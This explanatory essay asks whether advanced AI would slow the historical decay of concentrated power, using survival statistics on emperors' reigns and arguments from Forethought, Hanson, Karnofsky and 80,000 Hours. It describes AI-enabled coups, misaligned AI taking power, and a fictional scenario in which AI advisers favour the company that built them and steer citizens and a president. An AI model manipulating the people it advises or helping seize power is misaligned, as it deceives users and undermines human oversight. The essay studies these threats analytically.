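# Does advanced AI slow the historical decay of concentrated power?

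## What it means for power to decay, and how the speed is measured

The decay of concentrated power is the tendency of whoever dominates a country or market to lose that dominance over time. Emperors die or are overthrown by their own ministers, dynasties end, empires break up, and leading companies lose their position to rivals. In *What Can the Chinese Communist Party Learn from Chinese Emperors?*, Wang counts 49 Chinese dynasties between 221 BCE and 1911. They lasted 70 years on average, and the longest, the Tang, lasted 289.

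People who study how to govern artificial intelligence (AI) now ask whether it would change this pattern. Rulers and owners have always depended on other people, and many lost their positions to those people. Machines that did the work of officials, soldiers and staff might remove that danger or create new ones. Most of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Much of it also depends on alignment, the work of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers or owners intend, because a ruler gains little from a machine that serves someone else. As of December 2026, the strongest AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They still fall short of AGI, and the methods for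 aligning them remain imperfect.

### Who holds power, and what they hold

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. They borrow from the sociologist Max Weber, who defined power as the probability that someone can "carry out his own will despite resistance". A ruler, regime, state or company holds a dominant position when it can get its way in this sense.

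Historical datasets record when people took and left office, which is a cruder measure than how long they held power. A child emperor counts as reigning even if his regents decide everything. Of the 282 emperors in Wang's data, the elite forced 17 to abdicate, and those 17 had presumably lost power some time before they lost the title. Reign lengths therefore tend to overstate how long power lasted, and nobody knows by how much.

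Rulers, regimes, states and companies all hold dominant positions, and any one of them can fall while another stands. A regime is the set of formal and informal rules for choosing leaders and keeping them in power. China had 282 emperors across 49 dynasties, or nearly six per dynasty, so most emperors' exits left the regime in place. Dynasties also fell without the state collapsing. Li Yuan, who founded the Tang dynasty, had been a governor under the Sui. When Liu Bang's troops entered the Qin capital, his adviser Xiao He went straight for the palace maps, which were mainly useful for continuing to govern the same country.

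A regime can also end while its ruler stays, as in a self-coup, where a sitting leader unlawfully extends their own power. A company can dismiss its founder and keep its market, or lose the market and carry on for decades as a smaller firm. Rulers and empires also lose power at very different speeds. Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* puts the average lifespan of an empire at 220 years. That is about fifteen times as long as a typical Chinese emperor's reign. An argument that AI would keep rulers in office longer therefore does not by itself show that states or companies would hold power longer.

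### Hazard rates and half-lives

Survival analysis, a branch of statistics developed in medicine to study how long patients live, provides the tools for measuring how fast power decays. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance per year that a holder who still has the position loses it. Formally, the hazard at time t is f(t)/S(t), where S(t), the survival curve, is the share of holders still in place after t years, and f(t) is the rate at which holders are losing their positions at that moment, as a share of all who started. In humans, the hazard of death rises with age, so a person of eighty is more likely to die within the year than a person of thirty.

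If the hazard is instead some constant λ, the survival curve is

S(t) = e^(−λt)

and this exponential curve is the only one with a constant hazard, as Nikitin (2018), in *A Survey of Tests for Exponentiality with Application to Historic Data*, notes. The half-life, the time after which half of a group has lost its positions, is ln 2/λ, or about 0.693/λ. The mean duration is 1/λ, which is longer than the half-life because a few very long tenures pull the average up. The curve also has no memory: S(x + y) = S(x) × S(y). A ruler with thirty years on the throne has the same expected time ahead as one who took it yesterday.

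Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg, in *Here today, gone tomorrow?*, found this pattern among the emperors of China from 221 BCE to 1911 CE. Reigns ended at a constant rate, whatever social or economic tensions had built up, and their half-life was 10 years. That gives a λ of about 0.069 a year and a mean reign of 14.4 years. In any given year, an emperor had roughly a 6.7% chance of his reign ending. A quarter of reigns should last more than 20 years, and one in 32 should last more than 50. Nikitin gives the study's sample as 161 emperors, so about five should have reigned for more than 50 years.

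Haywood and colleagues found that length of rule did not depend on the emperor's age at accession, so a boy could not expect to reign longer than a man of fifty. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that reigns end simply because rulers age. Nikitin reports that Khmaladze's group proposed another explanation, in which a ruler faces many threats but is so well protected that only an exceptionally strong one succeeds. Rare events of that kind occur at random, in what statisticians call a Poisson process, and the waiting times between them follow the exponential curve.

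Wang's figures allow a rough check on whether a single rate could hold for two thousand years. Forty-nine dynasties of 70 years make 3,430 years of rule, which is more than the calendar allows because rival dynasties sometimes ruled parts of China at the same time. Divided among 282 emperors, that gives 12.2 years each, which is reasonably close to 14.4 given that the two figures come from different lists of emperors. Wang also reports a mean tenure of 10.8 years for the Mongol emperors and 17.8 for the Ming, a difference that could be due to chance rather than a change in the rate. The Ming had only sixteen emperors, and the average of so few reigns would typically differ from 14.4 by about 3.6 years by chance alone.

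### The Roman emperors

The findings for Rome are more disputed. In *Brittle power*, Khmaladze, Brownrigg and Haywood (2007) reported that the lengths of Roman emperors' reigns also followed an exponential distribution. They concluded that reigns ended unexpectedly, with no build-up of political or economic damage beforehand. Other statisticians who reanalysed the list of emperors mostly disagreed.

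El Barmi and McKeague (2013), in *Empirical likelihood-based tests for stochastic ordering*, tested whether the distribution of reign lengths changed over time. They divided 70 Roman emperors into the Principate (27 BCE to 235 CE), the Crisis of the Third Century (235 to 284) and the later, more despotic Dominate. Reigns were longest in the Dominate and shortest in the Crisis. The p-value was 0.0002, which means that if the periods had not differed, an ordering at least this clear would turn up in about two of every ten thousand samples. When they compared reigns before 235 with all later ones, they found no significant difference (p = 0.424), because the short reigns of the Crisis and the long reigns of the Dominate cancelled out. A hazard that appears constant across a whole empire can therefore be an average of quite different hazards in different eras.

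Nikitin and Volkova (2016) challenged the exponential curve in *Efficiency of Exponentiality Tests Based on a Special Property of Exponential Distribution*. They objected that Khmaladze's group had relied on a single, probably insensitive test, so they built two of their own. Both tests gave p-values below 0.0001 for all 76 emperors from Augustus to Theodosius I. For the 53 emperors from Nerva onwards, the p-values were 0.0011 and 0.0019. Haywood (2016) returned to the subject the same year in *A brief comment on exponentiality and reign lengths of emperors*.

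Nikitin's later survey is less one-sided than the 2016 paper. For the 53 later emperors, a constant hazard passes the Gini, Greenwood and Epps-Pulley tests but fails the Fisher and chi-square tests. The Moran test rejected a constant hazard in 2016 but favoured it in 2018. For the full list of 76 emperors, most tests reject it. A constant hazard is probably wrong for Rome as a whole. For the later emperors, the result depends on the test, and 53 reigns is a small sample for settling the question.

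Ramos, Costa and colleagues (2021), in *Power laws in the Roman Empire*, measured the time until an emperor died violently, whether by murder, by suicide or in battle. Of the 69 emperors between Augustus and Theodosius, 43 died this way. The risk was very high just after accession, fell steadily until the thirteenth year, jumped suddenly, and then fell again. The fitted curve implies a hazard of roughly 27% a year at the end of the first year, 4% after five years and 1.5% after twelve.

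The early drop is solid, but the jump at year 13 is less certain because far fewer emperors reigned that long, and Nero lost power just after that point, at 13.7 years. An earlier model by the engineer Joseph Saleh puts the start of the rise at about year 11 and the peak at year 15. When Ramos and colleagues added the Byzantine emperors, for a total of 175, their best fit needed four change points instead of one.

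A falling hazard has two possible explanations, and the difference matters for projecting it forward. Rulers may get better at keeping power, for instance by removing their rivals. Or weaker rulers may fall first, leaving a more secure group of survivors even if no individual ruler became safer. Ramos and colleagues found that emperors who inherited the throne lasted longer than those who gained it in other ways (p < 0.001), which suggests that at least some of the decline in hazard comes from weaker rulers falling first.

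### Competing causes

Ramos and colleagues counted only one way of losing a throne, while Haywood and colleagues counted all of them together. Separate ways of losing the same position are called competing causes. If they work independently, their hazard rates add up to the total hazard rate, λ = λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …. When the rates are constant, each cause's share of the total hazard equals its share of the exits.

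Wang sorted the exits of all 282 Chinese emperors by cause. Applying each cause's share to the total rate of 0.069 a year gives only an illustration, because the shares and the rate come from different lists of emperors.

| How emperors left office | Exits | Share | Hazard per year | Mean reign without this cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural death | 152 | 53.9% | 0.0374 | 31.3 years |
| Murder or removal by elites | 76 | 27.0% | 0.0187 | 19.7 years |
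| Civil war | 32 | 11.3% | 0.0079 | 16.3 years |
| External war | 7 | 2.5% | 0.0017 | 14.8 years |
| Murder by family | 6 | 2.1% | 0.0015 | 14.7 years |
| Other (poisonous elixirs, voluntary abdication, accident) | 9 | 3.2% | 0.0022 | 14.9 years |

The last column follows from a formula. Removing a cause that makes up a share s of the hazard λ leaves a hazard of λ(1 − s), which multiplies the mean duration by 1/(1 − s). Removing half the hazard raises the mean reign from 14.4 years to 28.9, and removing nine tenths raises it to 144.

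After natural death, elites were the greatest threat to an emperor, but removing that threat would have lengthened the average reign by only about five years, because natural death and rebels would have remained. Removing both elites and natural death would have raised the mean to 75 years. Even if the only remaining cause were external war, which ended seven reigns in more than two thousand years, the mean would have been about 580 years. A mean of a million years would require the total hazard to fall about 69,000-fold, so even rare causes would have to nearly disappear.

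The total rate at which reigns ended in the table stayed constant, which is surprising because more than half of the emperors died naturally and the risk of natural death rises with age. Violent removal may have become less likely as a reign went on, as it did in Rome's first thirteen years, while death from illness became more likely, so that the two roughly offset each other. In that case the constant rate is partly a coincidence, and removing one of the causes would change the shape of the curve as well as its length.

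The formula also assumes that the causes are independent, which they often are not. An empty treasury encourages both rebels and invaders, so a ruler who refilled it would reduce both hazards. The formula further assumes that no other cause grows to fill the gap, which Wang gives reason to doubt. The economist Gordon Tullock argued that hereditary succession protects a ruler because his son is wise to wait for him to die. If the father were never going to die naturally, the son would gain nothing by waiting, and murders would probably replace some of that 53.9%.

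It is also impossible to tell from the total which cause has changed. Dictators were 55 years old on average in 1950 and are about 65 now, while democratic leaders have stayed at about 55. Nyrup, a researcher at the University of Oslo, lists competing explanations, including that medicine keeps dictators alive longer and that dictators have become better at avoiding removal. These two explanations have different implications for what would happen if a new technology made removal even harder.

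### Slower decay and lock-in

"AI will entrench power" can mean at least three things, and people who argue about it often switch between them. One is somewhat slower decay, where AI removes one or two causes of decay and positions last two or three times as long. The average reign of a Chinese emperor, for example, would be 30 or 40 years instead of 14. Another is far slower decay, where AI removes nearly all the causes known from history and positions last centuries on average.

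Lock-in is a much stronger claim. *What is lock-in?* cites a definition by Stafforini and Vandermerwe, under which a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. The physicist Jess Riedel has a narrower definition, under which values are locked in when a single decision-making agency, built on AGI, stands at the top of the world order and its values do not change. Stead and Hobbs come close to this when they describe extreme power concentration as a self-reinforcing order that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse.

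The words "very probably" make the requirement stricter than a long mean duration. A position with a mean duration of a million years has only a 37% chance (e^(−1)) of lasting a million years. For a 90% chance of lasting even a thousand years, the hazard has to be about 0.0001 a year, some 660 times lower than that of the Chinese emperors. For a 90% chance of lasting a million years, it has to be 660,000 times lower. Good evidence that AI would make coups rarer therefore supports somewhat slower decay, but only weakly supports lock-in.

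These figures assume a constant hazard, which a self-reinforcing order would not have. When the hazard changes over time, the chance of surviving to time t is e raised to the negative of the total hazard up to t. If the hazard halves each time the tenure doubles, that total still grows without limit, so the position is certain to fall eventually, though it may take extremely long. If the hazard shrinks fast enough for the total to level off, some holders never fall. Ramos and colleagues had to allow for something like this, and they estimate that about a quarter of the emperors up to 395 would never have met a violent death. Those emperors still lost the throne to illness and old age. Lock-in would require the hazard from every cause, including the ruler's own death and foreign war, to fade in the same way.

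## The case that advanced AI would stop the decay

Adolf Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Soviet Union lasted 69. Both had secret police, censorship and a ruling party with no legal rivals. In 2008 the economist Bryan Caplan offered two reasons why such states change anyway. The first was that when a leader died, the next could have different ideas about how to run the country. Caplan judged succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. The second was that Soviet party members could see that people in non-totalitarian countries were "richer and happier", and they lost faith in their own system.

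The dates fit Caplan's point about succession. Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin's rule three years after Stalin died, and China began its market reforms two years after Mao Zedong died. But the Chinese Communist Party still governs, so a regime can change its beliefs without losing its dominant position. Caplan's reasons also suggest that a totalitarian state would last longer if its leader never died and there were no freer country to compare it with.

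Both reasons reappear in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), the most detailed argument that AI could stop the decay altogether. The paper is by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, and comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They argue that AGI would make it technically feasible to build an institution, such as a government, that pursued almost any chosen goal for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. The institution would have to preserve its goal in full detail, give every task to AI systems aligned with that goal, and stop anyone from disrupting it.

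### Four causes of past instability

Finnveden and colleagues discuss four things that have brought down governments in the past, though they do not claim that the list is complete. They use these examples to argue that the instability of past states is weak evidence about a world with AGI.

Foreign intervention has ended many states. The Aztec empire stood for about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their native allies conquered it. Foreigners can also unsettle a state without invading. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, then rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Foreign intervention would no longer be a threat if the world united under one government. Finnveden and colleagues argue that this could happen if a large enough part of the world wanted it, though they do not predict that it will. They add that the absence of a world government so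 far is only weak evidence against a future one, because the technology to run one has not existed for long.

Ageing and death remove leaders, and in democracies they also gradually change who the voters are. Medicine might one day end ageing, although an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests this would keep the average dictator in power only about four years longer. AI systems would not age, and an institution could store copies of them in many places so that no accident or assassin could remove them.

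Technological and social change can favour new values. Farming led larger groups to live close together, which favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Change of this kind would end if a society reached technological maturity, the point at which it had invented every major technology. It might stop mattering long before then. Finnveden and colleagues find it implausible that any invention would help a powerless group overtake a coalition that was already dominant and could make as many aligned AI workers as it liked.

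Internal rebellion sometimes succeeds because the soldiers or security forces a regime depends on turn against it, or stand aside while others attack. If aligned AI did their jobs, the regime would no longer depend on them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* that the same kind of workforce, loyal only to an institution's leaders, could also help those leaders seize power. Other rebellions succeed even though the regime's supporters fight back, but a regime that was strong enough compared with its population could rule those out.

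Natural death, elites, relatives, rebels and foreign armies account for 273 of the 282 exits of Chinese emperors in Wang's data. If AI removed all of these causes and left only poisonous elixirs, accidents and voluntary abdications, the average reign would rise from 14.4 years to about 450. Power would decay far more slowly, but it still wouldn't be locked in. The argument that AI could go further depends on how the institution would store its goal, staff itself and defend itself.

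### Storing a goal for a million years

An institution cannot pursue a goal for long if later generations forget it or misread it. Writing preserves only part of what its author meant. People can still read the Bible, but they cannot ask its authors about a moral dilemma created by a new technology. Finnveden and colleagues therefore propose storing whole minds. One method would be whole-brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular person's brain detailed enough to think as that person would. If that proved too difficult, an AGI could question the founders at length about awkward cases and answer later questions on their behalf. The institution's goal could be a ban on certain weapons, reverence for a particular religion, or whatever some group of people would have wanted.

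A stored mind is a very long string of digits, and hardware faults will eventually change some of them. The simplest remedy is to keep several copies and go with the majority. Suppose that each copy of a record is wrong with probability p = 0.01, and that the faults are independent. A majority vote of three copies errs when at least two of them are wrong, which has a probability of

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.0003

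or about 3 in 10,000. A vote of five errs when at least three are wrong:

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ ≈ 0.00001

or about once in 100,000. Each further pair of copies makes an error at least 25 times less likely.

Suppose each copy of a record has a 1% chance of going wrong each year, and once a year a machine compares the copies and repairs any that disagree with the majority. With five copies, the chance of losing the record is about 1 in 100,000 a year. With nine, it is about 1 in 80 million a year, which gives the record a 98.8% chance of lasting a million years.

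Engineers can protect a message more efficiently than by plain copying, since the noisy-channel theorem from information theory implies that they can make errors in a long enough message as rare as they like while lengthening it by only a constant factor. Computation is harder to protect than storage, because a mistake in one step carries over into the next. A basic solution is to split the work into parts, run each part on several machines and pass on the most common answer. A calculation of w steps then takes a number of steps proportional to w log w, so going from a million steps to a trillion only doubles the duplication needed for each step.

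These methods work only on digital data, which nearly all of today's AI systems use, and only when the faults are independent. A meteor that hits a computer, for example, destroys every copy inside it, so the institution would have to spread its copies across the Earth and replace any it lost. Finnveden and colleagues think that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could then wipe out the goal.

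### Aligned staff, and how their goals could drift

Rulers today must delegate to people, who also care about their own survival, status and sex lives. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AI systems could eventually be more dependable. Designers could give them a single overriding goal, test them in many simulated emergencies and perhaps read their thoughts directly. Nobody can yet do this reliably, and the researchers conceded in 2023 that humanity knew less about controlling advanced AI than about controlling people.

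They think that lock-in requires only an easier version of alignment. Human-level AI would be enough, so nobody would have to control a machine far more intelligent than its makers. The AI's values would not have to match the founders' exactly, because a founder might prefer one imperfect handover to an AI over a long series of imperfect handovers between human generations. A dominant institution could also ban rival AI systems, which would let it use slow and costly safety methods without falling behind. A government or company that was still using AI to get ahead of its rivals would not have this advantage, and would be under the same pressure as they are to neglect safety.

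Even if an AI started out aligned, error correction would not guarantee that it stayed aligned. Error correction ensures that a computer stores its data and runs its programs correctly. But an AI that acts in the world has to keep learning, and learning changes the system even when every calculation is correct. Human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought. If an AI's goals were mixed up with the rest of its thinking in the same way, new experience could alter them. The concepts that define a goal could also change their meaning. For example, an AI with the goal of keeping decisions democratic might have to decide whether a digital copy of a citizen should have a vote. Its decision could change its understanding of democracy, and error correction would then preserve the new understanding.

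Finnveden and colleagues suggest giving less power to systems that have learned a lot since their last thorough test. The institution could often reset its AI workers to a tested state. For jobs that need long experience, it could appoint less experienced AI supervisors to block anything catastrophic. For major decisions, it could consult fresh copies of the original AI. These copies would first have to learn about the present world, which might change their values. The institution would therefore give each copy a different summary, with the arguments in a different order, and compare the results.

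It would be a sign of drift if the copies' answers depended on the order of the arguments, or if a less-informed copy firmly rejected a conclusion after hearing an accurate summary of it. A majority vote would deal with random drift, in which one copy changes and the others do not. It would not help if the same argument persuaded every copy, because their errors would no longer be independent. In that case, the institution could stop its AI systems from considering the argument. At the extreme, it could halt philosophical inquiry, and then technological development, so that no situation arose that the founders had not planned for.

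Stopping progress would have its own dangers, since a society that stopped inventing things too early might be unable to leave Earth before the expanding Sun made it uninhabitable, a few billion years from now. Another complication is that if careful moral reasoning leads all minds to much the same conclusions, institutions that reasoned freely would end up with similar goals, whatever their founders had wanted. Only institutions that restricted inquiry could then preserve very different goals.

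### Defending a dominant position

The last step assumes an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance and wants to keep it. Finnveden and colleagues think it probably could. Natural disasters large enough to threaten civilisation are rare, and they would do most of their damage by filling the air with dust that blocks the sun for a few years. An AI civilisation with other sources of energy could survive that.

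Loyal AI systems would far outnumber the institution's human opponents, and it would have the resources to watch those opponents as closely as it needed to. It might only have to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power of similar strength, or settling parts of space beyond its control. The main remaining threats would be alien civilisations, the eventual exhaustion of usable resources, and physical events that affected the whole universe.

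In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how a dominant power might write a constitution and align an AGI to enforce it. Every military and police robot would obey that constitution and prevent anyone from building robots that did not. The power would keep copies of the AGI in several places and reload the original from time to time to check that its successors still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

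MacAskill's version depends less on world government. A single country could set up such a system within its own borders, and it would last if the country could keep its share of global power. That might be possible if defence became much easier than attack, so that no country could conquer another. Two countries could also sign a treaty for AI systems to enforce, if each could verify how the other's military and police AI worked.

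Two of MacAskill's other examples concern the people in a regime. In one, Stalin trains an AI to imitate his personality and copies it until every member of the Politburo, the police and the army is a version of him. Finnveden and colleagues give a reason to doubt that this would work. People partly want things for themselves, so copies of one person could come into conflict as each pursued its own happiness. An army of Stalins might therefore be less loyal than an army of AIs built to serve him. In the other example, the regime designs its future citizens, most of them AI, to support it. If it could be certain that they would never rebel, it would not need to watch them.

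### From feasible to likely

Finnveden and colleagues call the arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption "solid", but they are less certain about aligning AI systems and keeping them aligned. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they have no argument that rules out every source of drift. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift that it wanted to.

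They are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could give up progress altogether to do so. Their main worry about stability over a trillion years is alien civilisations. Leaving those aside, they think a stable society is more likely than not to be possible, and they suggest a probability of at least 20% as a more cautious figure.

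These judgements are all about what someone could build. Finnveden and colleagues say much less about whether anyone will, though they offer some reasons why people might try. AGI could speed up wars and political upheavals so much that leaders would need far more stable institutions just to last through their own lifetimes. Once they had built that much stability, adding more might take little extra effort. They could also start with institutions designed to stay stable for a few decades, then extend that period as the technology improved.

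They also use hazard rates to argue for eventual stability instead of decay. If a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state and can never leave it, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. At 0.1% a year, for example, the chance over a thousand years is 63%. The argument is sound, but it assumes that inescapable states exist, and it does not imply that the first one a society enters would keep today's rulers in power.

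MacAskill comes closer to a forecast. He expects uncertainty about how good the long-run future will be, measured as variance, to fall by about a third this century, with most of that fall coming from causes other than human extinction or AI taking power from humanity. He answers the objection that civilisation has always been in flux by comparing it to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably but always settles in a slot. Friction stops the ball, however, and people disagree about whether anything similar would end political upheaval. The forecast also doesn't estimate how long rulers will last, because MacAskill cares more about whether values persist than about whether any particular person or regime does.

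*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) gives a more direct estimate, putting the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, arrives this century and that someone solves alignment. The piece appeared under a pseudonym in Forethought's newsletter and on the online forum LessWrong on 26 November 2026.

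A head of government is involved in most of that risk. The two largest routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government allying with a leading AI company. Routes led by the head of an AI company total only about 8%. A company would first have to overcome its own government, which could notice it becoming too powerful and would have the means to stop it.

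The 23% comes partly from nonplus's gut estimates and partly from a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. The ranges around it are wide, and it is best read as one informed person's opinion. A reader who doubts its two assumptions would lower it. For example, someone who thought there was a 50% chance that both were true would get 11.5% from this scenario.

### What the case depends on

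Alignment matters most, and it has to work for whoever holds the dominant position. If it fails, Finnveden and colleagues think misaligned AI systems ruling the world is a more likely outcome than a return to the old pattern of rise and fall. Human rulers would then lose power, possibly to AI systems that kept it much longer than they had.

AI would also have to replace everyone a ruler depends on. A ruler who needed even a few hundred human engineers or officers would still be at risk from them.

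The defence against disruption works only for an institution that has already beaten its rivals or is safe behind strong defences. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers one way this could happen, in which the first project to build AGI grows into a world government. Without something like this, foreign rivals would remain a threat. The case is weaker still for companies, because most answer to governments that could break them up.

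Most of these arguments are about preserving a goal or a constitution, not keeping a person in power. If a ruler could still change the AI's instructions, others could try to control the AI by deceiving, threatening or replacing the ruler. A ruler who gave up the right to change the instructions would remove this danger but also lose control of the AI. Finnveden and colleagues accept that almost nobody may want to build an institution whose goal they could never change.

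Finally, lock-in would last only if there were almost no unforeseen causes of decay, and there would be no historical record of what brings down institutions in a world run by AI.

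## The case that dominant positions would keep eroding

The economist Robin Hanson suspects that one cause of decay, which he calls rot, might survive even in an institution that had beaten all its rivals. In his account, a large system becomes too complicated with age for the people running it to adapt. A world government that rotted could fail without an enemy or a coup. Other writers doubt that any ruler or company would defeat all its rivals, because too many people would anticipate the attempt or have time to respond.

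### Why large systems rot

Hanson's clearest example, in the Overcoming Bias post *Will World Government Rot?*, is software. Programmers keep adding features and adapting a program to new hardware and customers. Many of these changes tie together parts that used to be separate, so altering one part can break others. A program with 10 parts has 45 pairs that could become entangled, and one with 100 parts has 4,950. Changes take more and more work, and programmers make fewer of them. Reorganising the code, known as refactoring, helps only for a while. Companies eventually discard almost all large programs and write new ones from scratch.

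Legal systems seem to age in the same way, as laws become more numerous and more dependent on each other. Emperor Justinian had Roman law restructured and simplified in the sixth century, and Napoleon later adapted Justinian's code and spread it across Europe. Hanson also sees rot in firms, since older ones grow more slowly, and in empires, which have consistently risen and then fallen.

Some systems keep improving while their parts decay, because newcomers replace the parts that stop adapting. Life on Earth keeps accumulating innovations although individual organisms die, and an industry with many competing firms keeps innovating although individual firms stagnate. Innovation slows when a handful of firms dominate an industry, or when governments around the world regulate it heavily, as they do nuclear power. Hanson asks, without answering, whether a world government would be more like an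 open industry or a single ageing firm. But a world government would have no competitors to replace it. With no foreign threat, its leaders would also be freer to fight over spoils, suppress dissent and entrench themselves.

A world government's lack of competitors could also help it last. A decaying program disappears because someone writes a better one, and a decaying firm loses its customers to a rival, but a decaying world government might carry on. In another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson concedes that a world government could preserve itself more easily than other governments, even if it did harm. He also expects it to promise more than it could deliver.

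The evidence on firms is mixed as well. Hanson cites a 2015 study which found that a firm's risk of dying does not depend on its age, a constant hazard like that of the Chinese emperors. But older firms apparently grow more slowly, so they could still lose a dominant position. A company that grows by 2% a year in a market that grows by 5% loses half its market share in about 24 years, even if it never comes close to bankruptcy. Hanson has since added a 2023 study suggesting that premodern states became more fragile with age.

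### Whether AI could repair the rot

Companies abandon old software because changing it costs too much. A government with millions of AI programmers and lawyers might be able to rewrite its software and laws as often as it liked.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, gives a reason to doubt this for today's AI. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to a machine-learning conference in Seoul, he estimates that coding and debugging were only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what the software should do, testing and maintaining it, and taking responsibility for it. If AI made coding and debugging instant but changed nothing else, the job would still take about two thirds as long. AGI could by definition do the rest too. But deciding what a legal code should do is a political question, and people who profit from the existing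 laws would fight over their replacements. A ruler could ignore them only if AI had already made their support unnecessary.

Rewriting everything might also change what the institution was for. Hanson raises this problem in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software rots too, even though it doesn't age as a body does. Hanson concludes that immortality is far from enough to keep values stable. He also doubts that an AGI's values would sit in a separate module that stays the same while everything around it changes, as some people expect.

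Much of the dispute about institutional rot is over whether a goal can be kept in a module separate from everything else. If it can, AI workers could rebuild the laws, the software and even their own designs without changing the goal. Otherwise, each repair might alter the goal, and the institution would have to either leave the rot unrepaired or risk drifting from its goal.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest halting technological progress as a last resort against drift. A halt would also slow rot, because a government that faced few new demands would have little reason to modify its software or laws. Its people would be poorer than they could have been, but a ruler who cared most about staying in power might accept that.

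Hanson has come to worry about something similar. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he writes that a world government of any existing kind probably wouldn't last long, because such governments seem to become less competent and less accountable as they grow. He makes an exception for futarchy, a system he invented in which people choose goals and betting markets pick the policies most likely to achieve them. A world futarchy with the goal of preserving itself for as long as possible, while pleasing its residents, might be good at preventing rivals from emerging, and its population could shrink "comfortably toward extinction". But if existing kinds of government would fail because they are incompetent, advanced AI might make them competent without betting markets.

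However, only a ruler without rivals can safely let innovation stop. A country that stopped innovating while its neighbours continued would become easier to conquer every decade.

### Competition between societies

Hanson had already argued with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, about the effect of rivals. Karnofsky had proposed in a series of essays that this could be the most important century in history, partly because advanced AI could lead to societies that stayed stable for billions of years. Hanson objected that competition between societies would keep the world changing. After they briefly discussed this in the comments, Karnofsky wrote *Weak point in “most important century”*, in which he called his treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and tried to improve it.

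Karnofsky lists five things that have stopped past rulers from freezing their societies: death, the turnover of generations, the difficulty of monitoring everyone, natural events, and governments' own wish to improve people's lives. He thinks technology could greatly weaken all five. His extreme example is a society of digital people, who exist as computer simulations. A government that controlled the computers could watch everything they did and reset their world whenever something important changed. But he accepts that technology seems less likely to end competition, because a government with total control at home would still have to fear attack from abroad.

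Karnofsky gives three reasons why the attacks might stop anyway. One is that the first country to automate science might turn a lead of months into the equivalent of several centuries' progress, and use it to take control of the Earth. Hanson rejects the premise because he has long doubted that AI would improve so suddenly. AI researchers still disagree about it. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Ege Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Even an intelligence explosion would produce a single winner only if the leader's rivals were far enough behind.

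Karnofsky's other reasons do not depend on a single winner, and they resemble MacAskill's arguments about treaties and strong defences. The major powers might agree to divide the galaxy between them, or settlements in space might be easier to defend than to attack, though nobody knows whether they would be.

If competition continued, Karnofsky thinks its results might still be predictable: the most ambitious, productive and aggressive digital beings would fill most of the galaxy. Hanson's critique described a similar future, in which nearly everyone spends almost their whole existence working just to survive. In that world, the same kind of ruler, with the same values, might always win, but individual rulers would keep losing their dominant positions to rivals.

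Hanson also fears that attempts to prevent lock-in could cause it. MacAskill wants some institutions to limit competition between values, to give people time to work out which values are best. Hanson replies that any body strong enough to do this could become the permanent central power that MacAskill wants to avoid, though he expects even that power to face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. Karnofsky says he is "far from confident" in his reasoning, and that most of his case for this century's importance would hold even without lock-in.

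### Resistance from people who would lose power

Rivals at home might also stop anyone from becoming dominant. *Extreme power concentration*, by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, considers the argument that power will remain distributed by default. No country today earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns even 1%. Anyone who tried to dominate the world would therefore start with many opponents, most of whom would lose if the attempt succeeded. In democracies, these opponents include voters, journalists, civil society groups and politicians, who could redistribute the gains from automation and make it harder to misuse large AI workforces. Some people who wanted to seize power might also hold back for fear that the AI would turn on them.

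All of this depends on opponents knowing what is going on, and 80,000 Hours gives several reasons why they might not. Companies and governments could develop AI in secret, events could move too fast for people to follow, and people could come to rely on AI advisers that favoured the companies that built them. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a fictional company, Apex AI, which holds three of the nine seats on a US government council and also supplies the council's computer systems. The president proposes to block one of Apex's mergers, but the council's economic models predict collapse and the proposal is quietly dropped. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers about the merger are told that it is good for the country. Nobody stages a coup, so opponents have no obvious moment to act.

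Opponents would also need some way to resist, and strikes and uprisings would achieve little if AI did all the work and all the fighting. Resistance would therefore be most effective early on, while governments and companies still needed people. 80,000 Hours thinks extreme concentration is "far from guaranteed", but likely enough to be one of the world's most pressing problems.

Resistance to newcomers does not threaten those already in charge. A government that stops an AI company from becoming too powerful is protecting its own dominant position. Such resistance is a reason to think that nobody will come to rule everyone, but a much weaker reason to think that existing rulers will fall. It supports continued decay mainly by preserving their rivals.

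### Slow change through institutions

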